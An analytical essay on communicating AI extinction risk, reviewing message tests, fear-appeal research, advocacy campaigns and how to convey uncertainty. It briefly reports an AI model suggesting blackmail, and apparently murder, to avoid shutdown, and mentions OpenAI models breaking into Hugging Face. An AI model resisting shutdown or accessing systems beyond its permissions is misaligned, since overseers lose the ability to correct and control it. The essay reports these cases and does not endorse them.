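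Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. They seemed reassured when they read that AI has no consciousness. FrameWorks considers this reassurance an advantage, because people whose existential fears are "pushed to the background" can focus on what they can control.

But this is a poor reason to feel reassured, because an AI doesn't need feelings to escape human control. Someone can believe that OpenAI's models had no inner life and still accept that they broke into Hugging Face. FrameWorks calls its definition a simple starting point and warns that the same wording may lead people to think AI is objective and free of error. It doesn't treat the loss of concern about takeover as a similar side effect, though a group worried about takeover would.

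### Ranking messages against each other

The best-known evidence for leading with everyday harms is a message test in which existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues ran it on October 20 and 21, 2025, with 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message a little more than three times on average. This method, called best-worst or maximum difference scaling, prevents participants from giving every message top marks, as they could on an ordinary rating scale.

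The simplest way to score such a test is to take the share of a message's appearances in which people chose it as best and subtract the share in which they chose it as worst. A message that appears 1,000 times and gets 400 "best" and 150 "worst" choices scores 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. Every set of four produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of all the messages average about zero. The scores therefore rank the 18 messages against each other but don't measure whether any of them would move people to act.

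Messaging about jobs ranked first and messaging about children second. The three messages about children did about equally well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Participants more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The weapons result complicates Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that abstract, long-term dangers fail to move people. An AI-assisted biological weapon would also be a catastrophe, yet messages on this theme appealed especially to the oldest participants and to Trump voters. Perhaps people are more willing to act on a catastrophe when it involves a familiar kind of weapon and a human villain.

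Three messages are also a small sample for judging a whole theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme, which averages zero without it. Extinction might also have done better with a better message. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of message, but they acknowledge testing only a few of the possible messages.

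These advocates want protection against extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But because they work on campaigns, they do have an interest in concluding that the right campaign can mobilise the public.

The test's main limitation is that it ranks messages without measuring whether anyone changed their mind or acted. In the group's own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw job loss as a reason for political action. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

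### From opinion to signature

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested how far a message about jobs moves people towards acting. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

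The changes, in percentage points, are relative to people who read no statement:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement led to more support for intervention but no more signatures. Even without a statement, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign something. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did so on the website. Some of that gap may be because the survey offered the link only at the end.

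A couple of months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in what they wanted from politicians. By then Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, which may have overshadowed one short text. A campaign would also repeat its message many times. Still, the result suggests that a theme that wins support at first may not keep it.

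Battiston and colleagues didn't test a message about extinction, so nobody can conclude from their results that one would have done any better.

### Arguing for catastrophe directly

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on four small surveys of about 570 Americans in total, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Respondents estimated how likely it is that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, then read one of eleven arguments and gave a new estimate.

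In the main survey of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%. Initial estimates were fairly high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, merely that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates, but third from the top in how compelling they found it. This casts doubt on any study that asks people whether they find a message compelling, as a best-worst test roughly does.

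The choice of catastrophe seems to matter. The arguments that raised participants' estimates of the risk most were about familiar processes getting out of hand, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a rival species or an agent with its own goals had less effect. The argument from expert opinion ranked last, although campaigners often use it. It mentioned a 5% chance of extinction as an example of what experts think, and a commenter on the report suggests that participants who had given a higher figure may have moved down towards it.

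In the first survey, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people surveyed, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. In later rounds without the counterarguments, estimates tended to rise. AI Impacts calls the survey work "small and scrappy", and a result from 40 people could easily be a fluke. But it suggests a weakness in most message tests, which present only one side. In an election, people would also hear from opponents with tens of millions of dollars to spend.

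### The Future of Life Institute's campaign

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and the call to prohibit superintelligence, put jobs and children first in its television advertising. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced the campaign, "Protect What's Human", on February 9. The institute said it could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertisements, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026).

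*Protect what's human*, by Combs, describes two of the campaign's 60-second advertisements. In one, a narrator says that "our hands built America" and that the most important intelligence is human. In the other, the narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and says that machines can't raise children. The lines Combs quotes don't mention superintelligence or extinction. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son took his own life after long conversations with a chatbot, endorsed the campaign.

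The Future of Life Institute says its mission is to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks". Its website describes the advertising campaign as building a movement for regulation "to keep AI safe and under our control". A parent may read that as control over a chatbot in a child's bedroom, while an AI researcher may think of superintelligence. The phrase is strategically ambiguous, like a hospital's promise to put patients first.

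The broad message has won support from left-wing, right-wing and religious groups, whose coalition the institute announced in March 2026. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists some of the coalition's demands, including labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. But the Inquirer notes that these allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears. Despite the gentler theme, prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House still call the institute's efforts "doomerism", according to Dawn.

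### Whether it is honest

If a group's main fear is extinction, asking for support on other grounds can look like a trick. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, object to this. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, they write that policy has to be grounded in the real situation, "not in safe-seeming messaging". They admit that they have no special expertise in politics, but think that carefully couched arguments have achieved too little.

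Soares also thinks that caution can backfire. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner with an elected official. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence could start to wipe out humanity within as little as three years. The guests had avoided raising a concern that the official already had. This is only one anecdote, and Soares concedes that such stories don't always persuade people. Critics have also suggested that officials may just be telling their supporters what they want to hear.

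Defenders can reply that the everyday harms are real and that nobody has to list every reason for a law in order of personal importance. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may start with the patient's breathlessness on the stairs, even if the doctor is mostly thinking about cancer. This is tactful, but it would become deceptive if the patient asked about cancer and the doctor changed the subject.

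The comparison works only because giving up smoking helps with both problems. A law requiring companies to test chatbots before release could protect teenagers and also reveal dangerous abilities, so a campaigner can honestly recommend it to parents. But a law that covers only giant training runs might do nothing for a laid-off accountant, and a campaigner who promoted it as job protection would mislead people, even if every claim about job losses were true.

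Some philosophers would use the unrest from mass unemployment to win an international ban on advanced AI research, because they think a ban would save humanity. Workers who fear replacement might well want that ban, but they would still be entitled to know that its sponsors had another reason for it, since that reason would affect which compromises the sponsors would accept.

The institute's campaign does reasonably well by this standard. The institute has published its views on superintelligence under its own name, so anyone who looks it up can find them. But few people look up the sponsor of a television advertisement. The closing text, "Protect what's human, regulate AI", doesn't name a particular law, so a viewer can't check whether the rules the institute wants would save any jobs.

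*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests a more open approach: campaigners go to unions, churches and town halls, look for goals they share with the people there, and acknowledge that they also have their own agenda. This is easy in a conversation but harder in 60 seconds of television. Engagious recommends moving from present problems to future catastrophes, which would at least put both in the same message.

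Leading with the most frightening harm can also mislead people. The Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had a flop with one about a chatbot that suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail buried in Anthropic's research paper, and the video then got 10 million views. The detail was real, but a title about murder gives a poor idea of what usually happens in such an experiment. The story shows that a theme can lose a ranking of calls to action and still attract many clicks.

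### Whether it lasts

Transformer suggests that everyday concerns about AI may help get existential risk into legislation, though campaigners used to worry that these concerns would displace it altogether. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that people talk about what they are feeling now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

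Trippenbach and colleagues describe how public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment". They stress that it won't happen automatically, and that lawmakers could stop at age limits for chatbots.

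In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht points out that a mass movement would have to draw on very mixed motives, including fears about job losses. This is a serious weakness, because people with such different reasons can agree to "regulate AI" and then want different things. An accountant worried about her job might be satisfied with better unemployment benefits, and a parent with age checks, neither of which requires anyone to inspect a frontier laboratory. Their interests could also clash with those of people who fear extinction. If halting the development of stronger models caused a recession, the accountant might be among the first to oppose it.

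Supporters won't necessarily come to share the campaigners' deeper concern. One person who spent about a year at PauseAI first assumed that people who backed a pause for any reason would eventually accept the extinction argument, but later gave up on the strategy.

Talking directly about extinction risk has had some success with politicians. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues for opening with other harms, but it credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with using extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A parliamentarian in a private meeting has time to ask questions, unlike someone watching television, so the best opening may differ between the two audiences.

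The same article also says that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more communication about existential risk, and cites the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey for the claim that concern has held steady at around 60%. The two figures may come from differently worded questions. Until someone explains the difference, neither is good evidence that talking about extinction has put people off.

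A law can outlast the public anger that produced it. An age limit on chatbots does nothing about loss of control, but a testing agency with staff, a budget and the power to demand access to new models will still be there if parents lose interest in AI after a year. For people who fear catastrophe, the policies they ask for while the public is paying attention may therefore matter more than which harm they mention first.

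## Fear and what people are asked to do

The action a campaign asks people to take may also affect how they respond to the fear it causes. A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. Anti-smoking campaigns use fear appeals, and so do most people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Psychologists have argued for about seventy years about when fear appeals work.

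### Controlling the danger or the fear

*Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (Kim Witte, 1992) set out one of the best-known theories of fear appeals, the extended parallel process model, partly to explain why some of them fail. According to the model, the outcome depends on efficacy, which is people's belief that a proposed action would work and that they can carry it out.

Suppose a letter warns tenants that old boilers in their building may leak carbon monoxide, and advises them to buy an alarm. Each tenant goes through these steps:

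1. The tenant judges the threat. How bad would a leak be (severity), and could it happen in this flat (susceptibility)? If the threat seems low, the tenant throws the letter away.
2. If the threat seems high, the tenant becomes afraid and judges efficacy. Would an alarm go off in time (response efficacy), and can the tenant afford one and install it (self-efficacy)?
3. A tenant who answers yes to both buys the alarm. One who doesn't will try to feel less afraid instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the letter exaggerates.

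*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes a choice between controlling the danger and controlling the fear. Someone who controls only the fear feels better, but the danger may remain.

Threat and efficacy can combine in four ways, and there are real AI messages that roughly fit each:

| Threat | Efficacy | Message | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 80,000 Hours warns of catastrophe and tells readers how to influence a legislator | Action |
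| High | Low | The 2023 extinction statement names no step that a reader could take | Denial or avoidance |
| Low | High | FrameWorks recommends explaining that AI isn't conscious, so that people focus on what they can control | None |
| Low | Low | President Trump calls warnings about AI a "hoax" | None |

The last two responses are the same because people who see no threat never get as far as judging efficacy.

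Where a message belongs also depends on the reader. A senator who reads the extinction statement can think of several things to do about it, but a bus driver may not think of any.

### What the experiments support

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate groups of participants and 27,372 people in all. Each study compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or no message.

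The frightening messages had a modest effect, moving attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. A typical person who received one ended up closer to the message's position than about 61% of the comparison group.

As Witte predicted, messages had a larger effect when they included a statement about efficacy (0.43) than when they didn't (0.21). Messages also worked better if they described a threat as both severe and likely to affect the reader (0.39) than if they stressed neither (0.12). Messages that frightened people without offering a solution still persuaded them on average, contrary to the prediction that such messages backfire.

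Highly frightening messages were about as effective as moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison.

The finding that frightening messages work even without efficacy information may not apply to people who feel helpless. A poster that reads only "Smoking kills" gives no advice, but smokers already know they could try to quit. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) therefore distinguish messages that omit efficacy from those that cast doubt on it. A warning that humanity "will just lose" to a superintelligent AI is closer to the second kind.

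Some experiments in the meta-analysis compared high-efficacy and low-efficacy versions of a frightening message. In the largest, with 555 people, the high-efficacy version had an effect of 0.81 and the low-efficacy version had none. In two much smaller ones, the low-efficacy version seemed to backfire. But in an experiment about exercise, the message with no efficacy statement did best.

Other reviews agree more closely with Witte. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, by Witte and Mike Allen (2000), found that strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses. An encyclopedia entry, *Appeals* (2022), concludes that fear appeals work only when people believe in their efficacy. The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts the 127-article result with a 2013 meta-analysis that was less favourable to fear but covered only six studies.

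These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Tannenbaum and colleagues measured whether people moved towards the message's position, not whether they became defensive. A warning could persuade many people while driving a few into denial, and the average effect would still be positive.

### Dangers that one person can't remove

About four-fifths of the samples in the meta-analysis concerned health. Health advice usually lets people protect themselves. Smokers who quit lower their own risk of cancer, whatever other people do, and within weeks may find stairs easier to climb.

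Nobody can escape an AI catastrophe by changing their own habits. Only governments and companies can do much about it, so an ordinary person has to influence them. Writing to a legislator is easy enough, so self-efficacy is high, but response efficacy is low because so much has to happen after the letter arrives for it to have an effect.

Suppose the letter helps only if the legislator takes notice, a law passes, companies obey it and other countries adopt something similar. If each step has an even chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is 1 in 16. Even then, the law would probably have passed without that letter. Writing may still be worthwhile when the stakes are this high, as voting is, but it doesn't relieve fear the way a carbon monoxide alarm does.

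People's belief that they can succeed together then matters most. Psychologists call this belief collective efficacy, and a campaign can support it by showing that others are acting too.

There is also reason to expect fear to be of some use even when efficacy is low, because people who take no action can still matter politically. A smoker who becomes more hostile to smoking but keeps smoking gains little. A voter who becomes more worried about AI but never writes a letter, however, may still tell a pollster that the government should regulate it, and politicians read polls.

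### Fear and hope in articles about AI

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger directly tested the effect of fear in messages about AI. She later discussed the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk post. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One group read nothing about AI, and the other three read different versions of an article on how future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. The fear version covered only the dangers, the hope version stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

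The results differed by outcome:

- **Seeing the risk as high.** The fear article had the largest effect. The share who called existential risk from AI "extremely high" was 9%, compared with 2% in the control group. However, people found this article less credible than the others, which weakened its effect.
- **Support for a federal regulator.** All three articles raised it. The hope article did best, though the differences between the articles could be due to chance.
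- **Support for a six-month pause in AI development.** The fear article had the strongest effect.
- **Plans to read or talk about the risks.** The fear and hope articles both led to slightly stronger intentions than in the control group.

The result on support for a regulator fits Witte's model fairly well. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, and the hope article made regulation seem more effective. But more fearful people were also more likely to support a regulator, and the fear article didn't backfire, as Tannenbaum and colleagues would predict.

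Roniger wrote all three articles, so something other than their emotional tone could explain the differences. It was a first study, and Roniger admits testing too many things without firm predictions. The links between particular emotions and opinions are only correlations, because nobody can randomly assign people to feel afraid.

The study also measured stated plans, which are a poor guide to action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that fear made no difference.

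The kind of fear may matter too. In a British survey of 418 people, those who felt fear about climate change were more likely to support policies against it, while those who felt dread were less likely to. This is again only a correlation, but we would expect it if dread includes a sense that nothing will help.

### Do people recoil from talk of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues expect extinction messages to fail, based on terror management theory. According to this theory, people protect themselves from the fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's values, so reminders of death should make them hold on harder. The paper concludes that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" sets off these defences, and that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with a message about extinction.

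In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a short distraction, everyone rates one essay that praises their country and another that criticises it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly.

Larger studies have given the theory mixed support at best. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated a classic experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and could not reproduce the result under any conditions. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) found support for an earlier step in the theory. Across 22 laboratories, people who had written about their death were more likely to think of death-related words afterwards, for example by completing "COFF_ _" as "coffin". But the study did not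 test whether such thoughts make people defensive.

*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviews more than 600 studies of the theory's main prediction. It finds evidence of a real effect in some of them, but most were too small to be reliable, and many of the results may be spurious.

Even if the theory is right, preferring a patriotic essay is different from dismissing a warning about AI. The fear-appeal research gives more direct evidence, because 89 samples in the meta-analysis involved messages that mentioned death. Those messages had an average effect of 0.16 on the day people saw them, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't mention death. So talk of death may weaken a message at first, although the two sets of studies could differ in other ways. It doesn't seem to make people reject the message, and the effect measured more than two weeks later was 0.35.

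Trippenbach and colleagues also mention a counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion despite showing mass death. They explain that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may well be why the film worked, but it would mean that a message's effect depends on whether the audience can picture the danger, rather than on whether it mentions death. Terror management theory is therefore a weak explanation for why extinction messages came last in the group's own message test.

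### An evening at Harvard

An event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026 shows that some people will listen to the extinction argument and become more worried. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys of attendees before and after the event. Attendees were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 of the about 180 attendees.

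| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The average rose by only about six points, and most people didn't change their answer.

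The difference between newcomers and experts is interesting, but the groups are tiny. The 60% was nine people, and the 20% of experts who lowered their estimate were two people. Attendees rated their own expertise, and only after the event.

The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before Soares spoke was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who recoil from talk of extinction probably didn't attend, so the survey can't measure how common that reaction is.

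The study also had no control group, such as people who heard a talk by a sceptic. Some attendees may have raised their estimates because they sensed what the speaker wanted. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave early. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later or checked whether anyone had done anything about the risk.

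### Small requests for an enormous danger

Campaigners usually ask people to sign something, write to a legislator or talk to friends. These requests can seem so small next to the danger that people doubt the danger is real.

Asking for something as drastic as the danger could be worse, though. Few people can leave their jobs to work on AI safety, and someone told that nothing less will help may conclude that trying is pointless. 80,000 Hours handles this well. It would like people to switch careers, but it accepts that most can't and tells them to pick one smaller action and "start this week".

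A small request makes sense if the speaker explains how it could lead to something big. 80,000 Hours argues that the US government could stop a race to superintelligence fairly easily if it wanted to, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it, and they depend on extremely expensive machines from a handful of factories. It also cites surveys in which more than 90% of congressional staff said that a visit or a personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. The reader's letter is meant to change the government's priorities so that the government deals with the danger.

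The argument has gaps. Congressional staff gave their opinion of what sways a member, which is weaker evidence than a record of changed votes. They may also have been thinking of ordinary issues, not a demand to restrain one of the country's most valuable industries. Stopping American companies would also be only part of the solution. 80,000 Hours suggests that the United States could get China to stop too, through briefings, concessions, threats or, as a last resort, sabotage, but a reader may reasonably doubt that this would work.

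The three usual requests have different strengths. Signing a petition is easiest, but it shows little commitment, and most of the people who told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign one never did. A personal letter takes longer, and it is persuasive partly because of that effort. According to 80,000 Hours, form letters and identical emails count for much less. Almost anyone can talk to friends, but it is hard to know whether doing so had any effect.

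Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked about twice as well when they recommended doing something once (effect size 0.43) as when they recommended doing it repeatedly (0.21). This favours asking for one letter by Friday over asking people to post about AI for months. But political campaigns usually need people to keep going. A campaign could ask for a single action each time and report what happened after the last one. A report such as "Last month 400 of you wrote, and the committee has now scheduled a hearing" would also give people a reason to believe that writing works.

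Protesters can have the same problem with their demands. At the Stop the AI Race rally in March 2026, one demand was that chief executives commit to pausing AI development if everyone else does. Transformer calls such demands "hedged" and doubts they can rally many people. The condition is sensible, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind. But it makes success depend on every other company pausing too, so a passer-by may not see what joining the protest would achieve.

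### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man after the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. They found him outside OpenAI's headquarters about an hour after the attack, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair.

Press reports from the following days suggest that he was motivated by fear of AI. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, he was carrying a manifesto that warned of humanity's "extinction" and reportedly listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had also reportedly written 34 messages in PauseAI's public forum over about two years, according to Transformer. These are press accounts of an arrest, not court findings.

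PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and others worried about AI safety also quickly condemned the attack. Some people online blamed "AI doomers" for spreading the fear of extinction. Others cheered, and Transformer quotes social media users who joked about the attack or asked where they could contribute to bail.

Two days after the attack, police arrested two more people over a gunshot near Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, and it was unclear whether they had been targeting Altman.

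If the reports are accurate, the suspect believed that AI threatened humanity and used that belief to justify violence. That doesn't show that a particular message caused the attack. He could have picked up the idea from activists, books or the AI companies, whose leaders have warned about extinction for years. We also can't know what he would have done without that belief. He might have stayed at home, or found another cause and target.

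Nearly three-quarters of Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. If warnings about extinction do make violence more likely, they do so in very few people. A single case can't show what makes those people different, or that the warnings are harmless. Researchers would have to study many attacks and threats to see whether they become more common after people hear such warnings, and fortunately there have been too few attacks to do this.

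Witte's model doesn't explain the attack either, because it predicts that frightened people who feel powerless will avoid the subject. The lack of a political outlet, which Transformer points to, isn't an obvious explanation, since this suspect had spent time in an activist group's forum and had probably seen peaceful ways to act.

Speakers can take precautions without knowing what caused this attack. When they call a danger extreme, they can say plainly that violence is wrong and would not remove the danger, since hurting one executive would not stop the other companies. They can also avoid presenting the danger as the work of a few individuals, because an angry listener might conclude that getting rid of those people would solve the problem.

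## Uncertainty and trust in the speaker

People have to believe a campaigner before they will do what the campaigner asks. Being believed is hard for people who warn about AI, because they don't know how likely a catastrophe is and many of them work for companies that sell AI.

### What "we don't know" can mean

A speaker who says "we don't know" could be describing quite different situations:

- Uncertainty about a quantity: people agree on what they are measuring but know its value only roughly. The doubling time for the length of task AI can complete is an example.
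- Disagreement among experts: each expert may be fairly sure, but they contradict each other. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at almost 100%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).
- Ignorance of what could happen: nobody can list the possible outcomes. When refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons around 1930, they didn't judge the risk to the ozone layer to be small. Nobody had thought of it.

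More measurements usually narrow a range, so waiting for them can make sense. But they may not settle a disagreement between experts. Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't help either, since the midpoint between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's is 50%, which neither of them believes. It is more useful to know why experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) identified one camp that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent people can't control. The experts disagreed partly because some were more familiar than others with the main arguments about AI safety.

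No range or average covers a danger nobody has thought of. People can only prepare for it in general ways, such as making sure they can notice trouble early and undo decisions.

"We don't know whether AI will escape human control" sounds as if a measurement is missing. A lay listener would learn more from hearing that experts disagree, and what they disagree about.

### Words such as "likely"

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the group, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

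Kent's solution was to give each phrase a fixed range of odds. The IPCC does the same in its climate reports, where "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand these phrases. They showed 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked for the lowest and highest probabilities the writers could have meant. Some participants could look up the official meanings at any time.

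| Phrase | Official meaning | Read as intended, without the meanings | Read as intended, with the meanings available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

The test was so strict that someone who took "very likely" to mean 88% to 99% failed, because 88% is below the official minimum of 90%. Still, about a third of the people who weren't given the official meanings thought that even the highest probability the writers could have meant was below 90%.

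A much larger study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in every sample took the IPCC's phrases to mean something closer to 50% than intended. The average reading of "very likely" in Budescu's research was just 62%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Adding numbers raised the share of people who read the phrases as intended only from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

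If people read the probability phrases in AI warnings as closer to 50% than experts intend, those phrases will exaggerate small risks and play down large ones. An expert who calls extinction "very unlikely" and means 2% may leave readers thinking of 20%. An expert who calls a major cyberattack "very likely" may sound unsure. "A real possibility" has no official meaning. Budescu recommends putting a range of numbers next to the phrase every time.

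### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many experts avoid stating their uncertainty because they fear looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested whether this fear is justified. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One version gave only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third added only that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

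| What people read | Average trust in the number | Average trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not reliably change trust, while the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations. The vague sentence also slightly lowered trust in the writers in the first experiment, but not in the second. Some of the distrust was reasonable, because a reader who reads "somewhat higher or lower" can't tell whether the figure is off by a thousand or by half a million.

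*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found that, among 10,519 people who read Covid-19 statistics, giving a range with a number slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports more mixed results from older studies of health risks, in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence and 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

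These findings may be too encouraging for someone who forecasts AI catastrophes. The unemployment figure could be wrong by about 5% in either direction, whereas an honest range for the risk of catastrophe might run from below 1% to above 50%. The experiments also tested uncertainty about present facts, which van der Bles and colleagues note that people intuitively distinguish from uncertainty about the future. This research doesn't show whether a speaker would keep the audience's trust after giving such a wide range, though it does suggest that a vague "nobody can be sure" is no safer.

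### One number for catastrophe

AI researchers often sum up their fears in a single figure, "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures of more than 80% for Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, 20% for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Someone who says 20% takes the danger far more seriously than someone who says 0.01%, and that difference is hard to convey in words.

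Two people can both put the risk from AI at 10% and still disagree about what might happen, by when, and under what conditions. Suppose Ana means a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036 if companies carry on as they are. Ben means a 10% chance that by 2100 people will have permanently lost control of their future, though many may still be alive, and his figure allows for the chance that governments step in. If the risk were the same every year, Ana's figure would mean about 1% a year and Ben's about 0.14%. At Ana's yearly rate, the risk by 2100 would be about 54%.

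The condition in a p(doom) question can by itself change the figure a lot. The Harvard audience had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Someone who answered 50%, but who sees only a 40% chance of that happening and no danger otherwise, has an overall p(doom) of 20%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the probability isn't fixed, because the size of the risk depends on what people do.

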